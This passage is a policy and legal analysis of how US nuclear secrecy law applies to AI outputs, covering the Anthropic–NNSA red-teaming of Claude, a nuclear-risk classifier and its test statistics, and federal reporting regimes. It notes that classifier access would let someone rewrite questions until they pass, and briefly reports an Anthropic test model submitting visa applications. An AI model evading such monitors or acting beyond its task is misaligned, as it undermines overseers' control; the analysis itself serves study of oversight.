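All of this assumes that somebody can recognise Restricted Data. Read literally, "all data concerning" weapon design includes a design that would not work, but officials would have little reason to act on nonsense. A tester therefore needs to know whether the answer is right and whether the government has already declassified it. Mark and Scher mention that the Department of Energy keeps a list of its declassification decisions since 1946, and an edition is public. A tester could look up the general subject there, but an entry on a general fact does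 not show whether the details of an answer go beyond it. Officials use classification guides to decide that. The Department of Energy (2022) counted 128 of these guides in a review, and those on weapon design are generally secret. A person without a clearance can therefore suspect that an answer is Restricted Data but can rarely confirm it.

### How far the First Amendment protects AI text and weights

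Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person makes with a language model. They treat the model as a tool for expressing what the user means to say, so the words are the user's speech even if the model phrases them unexpectedly. The Supreme Court has also recognised the interests of listeners, including people who want to read foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has speech rights of its own, because courts gave corporations such rights on the ground that corporations consist of people.

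The tool argument fits someone who uses a model to write an essay better than someone who asks it how a weapon works. The person asking is trying to learn, so they would have to rely mainly on the right to read. If they then publish the answer, that is ordinary speech, and an order to stop them would be a prior restraint whether they wrote the text or prompted a model for it. Under the standard from the Pentagon Papers case, the government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for such an order against speculative AI risks. They accept that the case for one is stronger with nuclear weapons, since the government has direct evidence of what a bomb does.

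Mark and Scher expect weights to get less protection as speech than the algorithms used to train them, which engineers write, read and discuss. They rely mainly on litigation from the 1990s, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get an export licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The courts treated the program as speech because people could read it as part of academic work. Mark and Scher read the appeals decision as denying the same protection to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads, and they compare weights to object code. The decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled the matter.

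The Atomic Energy Act applies most clearly to outputs, which are readable text about weapons, but on this view they also have the strongest constitutional protection. Weights have the weakest protection, but it is least clear that the Act applies to them. To show that weights are Restricted Data, the government would have to argue that they hold information about weapons. That would make it hard to also argue that they are not speech because they are only instructions to a machine.

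The government could win even if a court found the weights partly expressive. A restriction aimed at content has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and courts often accept national security as one. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid people from training designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution without proving that an attack was imminent. They also cite a 2008 Arizona case in which an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the judge let the prosecution go ahead.

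### Whether the Act displaces state AI laws

Zhang and Henderson raise the secrecy question largely because it affects what states can regulate. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models liable for mass casualties from weapons, including nuclear ones, that someone created with those models. Critics said national security was a federal matter, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Zhang and Henderson think the critics may have been right about the law on nuclear information. They argue that the Atomic Energy Act may regulate that subject so completely that states cannot legislate on it at all, which is called field preemption. One reason is that the Act lacks a savings clause, a provision that preserves state law.

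That last claim is too strong. Section 2021 of the Act, which covers cooperation with the states, says in subsection (k) that it does not affect their power to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. The Supreme Court considered this provision in 1983, when it upheld a California moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that a jury applying state law could award punitive damages over plutonium contamination, although only the federal government could regulate safety at the plant.

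Neither case was about secrecy, where the argument for exclusive federal control is stronger. States have no say in what is Restricted Data, and a state law that made developers publish the details of their tests for nuclear capabilities could require a disclosure that the Act forbids. SB 1047's liability for a disaster that had already happened looks more like *Silkwood*. Preemption under the Act would remove only the nuclear part of such a law, since the Act does not cover pathogens or computer intrusions. Congress could preempt much more. An early version of the 2025 federal budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years.

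### Why a tester may prefer not to ask

Someone who tests a model for nuclear knowledge is deliberately trying to make it produce Restricted Data. O'Brien and colleagues list the legal risk of such testing among the reasons that companies and researchers may not report findings. Receiving or mishandling a nuclear secret by prompting a model could bring criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, the main law against leaking defence secrets, although they say the use of AI may raise new legal questions. They also describe cases where the check itself is a crime, as when the only way to prove that a model can design an illegal drug is to make the drug.

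The Atomic Energy Act threatens an honest tester less than their account suggests. They cite section 2276 for receiving Restricted Data, but that section covers tampering with records. The offence of acquiring the data is in section 2275 and requires hostile intent. The Espionage Act is harsher in one respect, because it can punish a person without authority who wilfully keeps defence documents and fails to hand them to an official entitled to have them. Courts have generally limited the Act to information the government has closely guarded, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that text a model had assembled from public sources meets that test.

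Prosecutions are also rare. Mark and Scher explain that a trial may force the government to reveal or confirm the secret it wants to protect. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli agent, had shared Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, yet prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act. Prosecutors seem very unlikely to charge someone who tested a model in good faith and reported the result. But testing brings a small company no legal benefit, and a cautious lawyer may still advise it to leave nuclear questions out of its tests.

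O'Brien and colleagues want the government office that receives findings to work with Congress and other agencies so that companies can report without risking liability, loss of trade secrets or damage to their reputation. They also want protection for whistleblowers. The government might remove much of the fear of reporting without a new law. Since the Attorney General controls prosecutions under the Act, the Justice Department could announce that it will not charge people for good-faith testing. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy for security researchers who might be charged under the federal law against computer hacking.

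The Department of Energy does not appear to have published guidance for private developers on when an output is Restricted Data or what to do if it is. The closest document is *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy for the department's own staff that was updated slightly in January 2026. It warns employees that AI tools may produce "controlled information" and tells them to handle any such output as a data spill under existing procedures. The department thus acknowledges that a model's output can be sensitive even if nobody put secrets into the prompt. The policy does not cover research or AI in national security systems, and it does not explain how to tell whether an output is controlled.

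There is also little published legal commentary. Zhang and Henderson address the question directly, while Mark and Scher discuss the Act mainly as a precedent for classifying AI research. Zhang and Henderson ask the government for clear thresholds and a process open to smaller developers, since informal conversations with officials may work only for a few large ones. Anthropic avoided part of the problem by working with NNSA, whose staff have clearances.

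### A small developer with a worrying answer

Suppose a company of fourteen people plans to publish the weights of a new model in ten days. Nobody there has a security clearance or knows anyone in the Energy Department. During the final safety tests, an engineer asks the model a general question about nuclear weapons and gets a confident answer that includes a detail she cannot find in her textbooks. The model may have invented it.

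Her testing software has already saved the exchange in a database that all fourteen employees can read, and the cloud provider has backed it up. Normally she would ask the same question fifty more times to see how often the answer came back, because a single answer is weak evidence of a capability. But here every run might create another secret document, so she would do better to stop, restrict access to the database, and write down the model version, the time and the names of those who have seen the answer. The prompt needs the same protection as the answer, because anyone with the prompt and the published weights could probably reproduce the answer.

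She may want to delete everything. If she has no intent to injure the country, doing so would probably not break the Act's rule on destroying records. But it would remove evidence that officials need and might later look like concealment, and the model could still produce the answer. Under *10 C.F.R. § 1016.19*, companies with a government permit to use Restricted Data must mark information they have produced and are unsure about "Confidential, Restricted Data" and ask the department. This company has no permit and no approved place to store secrets. The most defensible course is probably to keep one encrypted copy offline, held by one or two people, and to ask officials what to do about the backup.

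Checking whether the answer is correct is harder, because almost every method sends the text to someone else. Entering it into a search engine or a rival's chatbot, or emailing it to a physics professor, would create a new copy. A retired weapons designer might recognise the detail at once, but even confirming it could communicate Restricted Data, and as a former insider he could be fined under section 2277. Officials face a similar constraint. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which revised its rules on Restricted Data, warns that commenting on possible secrets in open literature can cause damage. A comment can show an adversary which of many published claims is true. The company could therefore report the answer and never learn whether it was correct.

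The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is the natural contact for a developer, but it does not focus on nuclear weapons. NNSA has people who can judge the model's answer. The Energy Department's Office of Classification interprets the rules on Restricted Data and reviews documents, so it is the sensible first call for a company that needs to know what it has and how to handle it. The department's regulations include a process for submitting questions, but the company should check the current text because *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, the relevant part of the Code of Federal Regulations, changed around the start of July 2026. On the phone, the engineer should say that a model has produced text that may concern weapon design and ask how to deliver it. She should not read the text aloud or attach it to an email.

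The company must then decide whether to publish on the tenth day. Before the test, it could honestly say it had no particular reason to think its model could give such an answer. If officials ask for a delay and it publishes anyway, a prosecutor would have a much stronger argument on "reason to believe". A competitor that never asked its model about nuclear weapons can release it on schedule.

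## What Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration did together

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dealt with the legal risk of testing models on its own by letting government experts ask the questions. Anthropic says that in April 2024 it became the first leading AI developer to have NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories evaluate a model in a Top Secret computing environment. If Claude had produced Restricted Data there, people with clearances would have seen it on computers meant for classified information, whereas an engineer asking the same question on a company laptop would have neither protection.

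### A year of questions in a secure environment

NNSA's staff first tested Claude 3 Sonnet. They then moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic introduced in June 2024, under a pilot programme that ran until February 2025. They wanted to know whether someone could use Claude for harmful nuclear purposes, such as developing a weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

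The work began as a voluntary arrangement about six months before President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. It also ran alongside the testing agreement that Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke for the project. Any serious findings would have gone to the part of government that works to stop others from getting a bomb.

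Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, because the subject was sensitive. But it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests, which suggests that NNSA had told the company at least something.

The public record does not show whether Claude gave NNSA's experts answers that worried them, or gave them little of value and both sides decided to prepare for stronger models. Nobody has published the tasks, the scores or any comparison with people working without Claude. Anthropic and NNSA went on to build a filter, but a cautious company would do that in either case.

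### A list of warning signs that the company could read

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began working on ways to reduce the risk. NNSA used its test results to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that help distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic wrote in an August 2025 account of the project that NNSA had developed the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company's team. It is unclear whether the list was unclassified, because Anthropic did not state the level and some of the staff who received the list may have held clearances.

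Neither side has published the indicators. In a made-up example, a student asking why power reactors use low-enriched uranium would show none of them, while a user asking how to hide equipment purchases from export inspectors might show several. A good list also has to deal with less obvious cases, such as a historian asking detailed questions about the Manhattan Project.

Writing the list so that a company could read it probably made the resulting filter less accurate. Suppose that a seemingly dull question about some material is a strong sign of weapons work, but only because of a fact that is still secret. NNSA could not put that question on a list for people without clearances, because they could infer from it that the material matters. The filter would then miss a question that a well-informed foreign programme might ask. It should do better against people who know less and ask more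 directly. Novices also stand to gain more from a chatbot than an experienced weapons team does, so this is a reasonable compromise, though only NNSA could say how much accuracy was lost.

### How the two sides built and checked the filter

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the indicators to build a classifier, an AI system that labels text. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter, but it identifies conversations about nuclear weapons that look harmful. The company and the agency then had to test it without sharing their best evidence, because NNSA's knowledge of what a dangerous question looks like was classified and Anthropic had promised to protect its real conversations. An Anthropic spokesperson gave privacy as the reason for not using real conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

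Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on invented conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some harmful and some harmless, so that each had a known correct label. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores agreed with the intended labels and gave feedback. Anthropic then adjusted the system, and they repeated the cycle.

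| Material | NNSA | Anthropic | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's questions in the secure environment and Claude's answers | Saw them | Received some findings, extent unknown | Nothing |
| List of risk indicators | Wrote it | Received it | Nothing |
| Invented test prompts | Supplied examples and checked results | Generated most of them | Approximate number and overall scores |
| Users' conversations | Did not need them | Held them | Nothing |

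NNSA judged whether particular prompts were harmful without having to give its classified reasons. Enough of these judgements would eventually reveal something about the reasons, so the method protects secrets better over a few hundred prompts than over a million. Anthropic learned how well the classifier worked without showing NNSA its customers' conversations, which matters to customers who would not want a nuclear weapons agency reading them.

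Testing on invented data can miss errors that the test and the classifier share. The same agency wrote the indicators the classifier was based on and the examples the prompts were based on. If both left out some route to a weapon, the classifier would miss questions about that route and the score would not change. The overlap may also have been more direct, since Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used the prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. Anthropic's own account mentions them only as a test set, but also describes changing the classifier after each round of feedback. Repeatedly adjusting a classifier against the same prompts tends to raise its score on those prompts by more than it improves performance on new ones, and Anthropic did not say whether it kept a fresh set for a final test.

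### What the percentages imply

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 prompts. Anthropic did not say how many were harmful, but readers can estimate the number from these figures.

Since there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These errors were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so roughly 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 harmless prompts. A set of 312 prompts, with 231 harmful ones of which the classifier missed 12, would reproduce the published percentages exactly.

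The classifier flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts, which puts the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags) at 3.7%. At that rate, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 80 prompts, because 0.963^80 is about 0.05. The true rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to show that. The detection rate is better supported because it rests on about 230 harmful prompts, and its 95% range, by the usual method, is about 91% to 97%. Both ranges assume that the prompts are a fair sample of what users write, but these prompts were invented, so they are not.

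Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, which is a lot to conclude from about 80 invented prompts. The two kinds of error are also easy to confuse. Axios first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations marked harmful, then corrected its story to say they were harmful conversations marked harmless.

The false-positive rate matters so much because real misuse is rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Both figures are illustrative, since Anthropic has not published either rate for real traffic. In a million conversations, a classifier with a 94.8% detection rate would flag about 95 of the 100 concerning ones, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

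| Assumed false-positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Correct flags per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |

The bottom row is too pessimistic as a forecast. The harmless prompts in the test were presumably about nuclear subjects, since the test was meant to separate weapons talk from energy, medicine and policy. Most of what people ask Claude has nothing to do with any of these, and a decent classifier would hardly ever flag it. But even among nuclear conversations alone, false alarms can still far outnumber real attempts to get help with a weapon. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations concern nuclear subjects and just one of them is a real attempt. At a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, the classifier would raise about 37 false alarms for that one case.

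If 1 conversation in 10,000 is concerning, the classifier's false-positive rate would have to be below about 1 in 10,500 for half its flags to be right. To show that with 95% confidence, Anthropic would need to run about 32,000 harmless conversations through the classifier without a false alarm. It could use its own traffic for this, without NNSA's help, if it could reliably tell that the conversations were harmless.

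The overall accuracy of 96.2% is even less informative about real use, because it depends on the mix of prompts. On the same illustrative traffic, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

### What happened with real users

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, which it described as an experimental addition to its existing safeguards. It reported that the classifier still performed well, although real conversations were more complex and surprising than the invented ones. It gave no percentages for this stage.

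Events in the Middle East had meanwhile led many people to talk about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of their conversations. Anthropic did not name the events, but Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. False alarms like these are to be expected after a test with 80 harmless prompts, and news makes them more common. If harmless talk about nuclear weapons rises tenfold in a week, false alarms rise roughly tenfold, while the number of people trying to build a bomb presumably stays about the same.

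Anthropic caught these errors with a further step, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about uranium enrichment looks less concerning alongside a dozen others about that morning's headlines. In the 0.1% case above, suppose this step cleared 95% of the false flags but also 10% of the correct ones. That would leave about 50 false flags and 85 correct ones, so 63% of the remaining flags would be correct instead of 9%. The share of concerning conversations caught would fall from 95% to 85%. These rates are invented too, but they show why it makes sense to judge the whole process and not the classifier alone.

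As evidence that the classifier caught harmful conversations in use, Anthropic reported that it had flagged prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers. They did not know the classifier was running and had sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing. This is stronger evidence than a planned demonstration, because nobody wrote the prompts with the classifier in mind. Still, it doesn't show how well the classifier would catch a careful adversary who tried to make prompts look harmless. Anthropic did not mention catching any outside user.

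The classifier also can't catch concerning conversations in traffic it doesn't monitor, and Anthropic did not give the share it monitored. If that share was a tenth, a classifier that catches 94.8% of the concerning conversations it reads would catch about 9.5% of them overall. Someone working on a weapon would probably have many conversations, which raises the chance of catching at least one, but only if the misses are unrelated. A user whose questions fall outside NNSA's indicators could be missed every time.

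### Heidy Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the project rests on a mistake. Wired published her criticism in October 2025 (Gault, 2025, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*). According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she regards Anthropic's promise as both "a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there are no secrets for the classifier to block.

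Anthropic presumably trains Claude on public and licensed text, while the government keeps weapon designs in closed systems. If the model does not contain those secrets, NNSA's testers could question it for a year and find nothing, and Anthropic could then announce a filter against a danger that never existed. The announcement would also help Anthropic look responsible and help NNSA be seen as having a role in AI.

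The weak step in the argument is the assumption that a model can reveal only secrets that someone put into its training data. In the *Progressive* case, Howard Morland pieced his article together without a clearance. A model trained on far more text than he read could in principle make similar connections. Its training data may also include documents that the government released by mistake, like the reports on the library shelves at Los Alamos. Khlaaf may well be right about whether Claude could do anything useful with them in 2025, but that is a separate question.

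Her conclusion also leaves out that the classifier can identify worrying users. Someone who spends a week trying to get bomb-making help from Claude may be worth a company's attention even if they learn nothing. A company also needs to build a filter before its models can help with a weapon. Anthropic's stated reason for the work was partly about future models. Two months before the Wired article, it wrote that developers need to keep watching whether models can give users dangerous technical knowledge "as AI models become more capable".

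This is a fair defence of building the classifier, but it does not show that the classifier has reduced any risk so far. That depends on how Claude answered NNSA's questions with its safeguards off, and whether those answers went beyond what the same person could find in a library. NNSA is in a position to know. If they did not, Khlaaf is right about the present, and Anthropic's case depends on later models.

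The word "safeguards" also causes confusion, because nuclear specialists use it more narrowly than AI companies do. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) gives the objective of nuclear safeguards as deterring the spread of weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. International inspectors do this partly by comparing the amount of uranium a country declares with the amount they measure. A company monitoring chats has no such inventory, so it has to use tests, like the one with the invented prompts, to estimate how many harmful conversations it missed.

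### What outsiders cannot check

The published figures come from Anthropic. NNSA checked the labels but does not seem to have issued a report of its own, and no independent researcher has the indicators, the prompts or the classifier. There are good reasons to withhold all three. Someone who had the classifier could rewrite a question until the classifier let it through, and the list of indicators would show foreign governments what American officials look for.

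Those reasons do not cover everything that Anthropic left out. It could probably publish the number of harmless prompts, the share of traffic it monitors, and the number of flags that survived review without helping anyone evade the system. It could also say whether it tested the final version on new prompts. NNSA could say in one sentence whether it thought Claude gave meaningful help to a would-be weapon-maker. It might hesitate to do even that, because a "yes" would point such people to the model. If it said "no" and later went silent, people could easily infer that the answer had changed.

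### Passing the method to other developers

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and hoped it would be a "blueprint" for any developer that wanted to work with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

Other companies can copy the filter from the blueprint more easily than they can copy the evaluation. Installing a text classifier is not hard, at least for a company that runs its own chatbot. The year that NNSA's staff spent on one company's models is harder to copy. NNSA would not have to repeat all of that work, because its indicators describe what users ask, not how Claude answers, and a question about weapon design is much the same whichever chatbot receives it. But a capability finding is about a particular model, so a rival with a stronger model would learn nothing from NNSA's tests of Claude about what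 its own model could do.

It does not suit developers who publish their weights, because users can run those models without any filter. For them, nearly all the value of working with NNSA would come from testing before release. Anthropic also did not explain how a small developer would get NNSA's attention, and the agency has a limited number of experts who know enough to judge an answer about weapon design.

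### Whether the work survived the 2026 dispute

Anthropic and the Energy Department appeared to be on good terms at the end of 2025, when they announced a multi-year partnership under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. In the announcement, Anthropic listed the nuclear classifier among its "past projects" with the department. This probably means only that they had finished building it, since Anthropic had said in August that its evaluations with NNSA were continuing.

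By then, the department was a customer as well as a tester. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons and has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out that would have ended in late August, as The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic's AI* reported. The dispute, which was unrelated to NNSA's tests, arose because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Defense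 Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 4 March, which stopped the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their operations.

NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so the Pentagon's designation did not bind it directly, but the President's order did. Within days an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Red-teaming may or may not count as a "use". An agency testing a model for dangers does not rely on it the way a laboratory scientist does when asking it to write code. But the testers have to run Anthropic's software on government computers, and officials under orders from the President would have had little reason to risk reading the word narrowly.

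A federal judge, Rita Lin, then temporarily blocked the supply-chain designation, but the government claimed that it remained in force under a separate law, according to HackerNoon's *London Is Coming for Anthropic*. That article is an opinion piece, so it is a weak source for a court ruling. The lawsuit over the order to agencies was still running in mid-June, according to Sekulich (2026), *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns*.

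Some agencies kept working with Anthropic anyway. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved a plan for the National Security Agency (the NSA, a different body from NNSA) to keep receiving Anthropic's models. She did so because Anthropic's Mythos model could run on the older chips in the NSA's classified networks, while rival models needed newer ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which cites the New York Times. In June an official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The same report mentions that the company and US agencies had recently cooperated to test for such weaknesses.

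These cases show that the order did not end all testing, but they are poor evidence about the nuclear work because the NSA had an immediate need for the model. NNSA mainly wanted to find out what other people might do with Claude, and that work is easier to postpone. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced the outcome of the Energy Department's review, and it is not publicly clear whether NNSA is still testing new Claude models.

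The classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, so it would keep working without NNSA. If the agency stopped updating the indicators, the classifier would slowly become less accurate as users changed how they asked questions. A pause in red-teaming would matter sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a large increase in its capabilities. The models that NNSA is known to have tested, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and their results are weak evidence of what Mythos could do with a question about weapon design. Anthropic's staff could question Mythos themselves, but like the engineer, they would have answers they could not verify and might not be allowed to keep.

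## Where findings go now in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Anthropic chose to work with NNSA, and nearly every other way for an American developer to report a capability finding to the federal government is also voluntary. The main exception lasted from late 2023 until January 2025.

### Compulsory reports and their repeal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closer than any other federal rule to requiring companies to report capability findings. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies using more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to explain how they protected the model's weights from theft and report their red-teaming results. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, those reports had to include any results on whether the model could copy itself,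 find and exploit software flaws, or make it easier for non-state groups to get biological weapons.

Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey private industry. The reports went to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which mostly runs export controls. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, and expected it to affect no more than 15 companies. It never finalized the rule. President Trump ended the reporting duty when he revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither he nor Congress has since created another general duty to report test results to a federal agency.

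### The 2024 memorandum and the 2025 plan

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 divided the testing of AI models among agencies. It made the US AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers and told it to run voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models acting on their own. The Energy Department was responsible for nuclear risk. The NSA was to build classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

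The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. NNSA had 120 days to start building a system that could test models quickly in both classified and unclassified settings, using Restricted Data where necessary. It then had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right classification level. The tests were to include models that NNSA had fine-tuned to bring out more of their capabilities. These deadlines applied to agencies, and a developer could still decline to hand over its model.

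Under the memorandum, if any agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute was also to tell the developer and pass on advice about reducing the risk. A company that had dealt only with the institute would therefore hear about a problem from people it knew, even if the NSA had found it.

In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired TRAINS, an interagency taskforce on testing. The taskforce did not give companies a new office to report to and had no power to demand anything from them.

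The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept much of this arrangement. It recommended that CAISI, as the institute was now called, lead the evaluation of advanced models for national security risks, together with agencies that had expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also recommended a centre, under the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure could share information on AI-related security threats. The plan called for NIST to bring AI into the government's existing procedures for responding to incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, opens with that passage. The plan's recommendations were addressed to agencies and created no duties for developers.

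### What changed in June 2026

Executive Order 14409, President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI, gave the work on new models to the Treasury, Defense (through NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA), according to the text the White House sent for publication. The departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up classified tests of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, through NIST. The order does not name the Energy Department or the Department of Health and Human Services, although it lets the three departments coordinate with others "as appropriate".

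Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government may then help choose those partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a basis for compulsory licensing or approval before release.

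The order does not specify which office a developer should contact first. A developer with a cyber finding might reasonably call either NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, or CAISSI, industry's usual contact for testing. The order covers only cyber abilities, so it gives no guidance to a developer with a biological finding.

The Congressional Research Service says voluntary review leaves gaps if a large developer does not take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally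 funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, assess the models first and leave the final decision to officials. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since a company currently cannot tell whether it would qualify.

The government has other ways to press a developer even when the arrangement is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service mentions a separate approach, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A company deciding whether to report a worrying result has to consider that the government may respond with more than advice.

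Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It cancels and replaces the October 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", and is mainly about getting advanced models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. A month earlier, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

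The new memorandum contains no instruction to test models for nuclear risk. Its addressees include the Energy Secretary but not the Commerce Secretary, and it gives CAISI no role. NSA and the Director of National Intelligence are to write standard methods for testing AI in national security. The Energy and Defense Departments, intelligence officials and NSA are to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming and sharing threat intelligence. The stated aim of these partnerships is to protect American AI from theft and other attacks, which is a different task from testing whether a model would help a terrorist.

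NNSA can still test models, because its nuclear responsibilities rest on statutes and the memorandum does not change agencies' legal powers. But there is no longer a public presidential instruction for NNSA to test them or to finish within 30 days. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by early September 2026, which may cover nuclear testing of models, since the subject would suit a secret document.

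Under one clause, which bears on the dispute with Anthropic, agencies are to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to disable an AI system that the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the listed reasons include "test and evaluation arrangements". So an agency could in principle stop buying a company's products but keep testing its models, provided it told two senior White House advisers in writing within 30 days.

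### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported that the group would review how companies already report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could better use its existing powers to respond. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the group's charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards.

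The task force adopted the charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, including biosecurity (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Nuclear weapons are not one of the three, though they might come under "dual-use applications", which the advisers will consider alongside biosecurity.

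Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for building a reporting system for AI companies, meant to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so the warning carried no new penalty.

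Michael's system, as publicly described so far, would collect incidents and vulnerabilities. Nothing shows that a developer would use it to report a test in which a model helped a novice culture a virus, but it could easily grow to include such reports. If it did, a single system run from the Pentagon would be quite different from the civilian contact point that the 2024 memorandum set up at Commerce.

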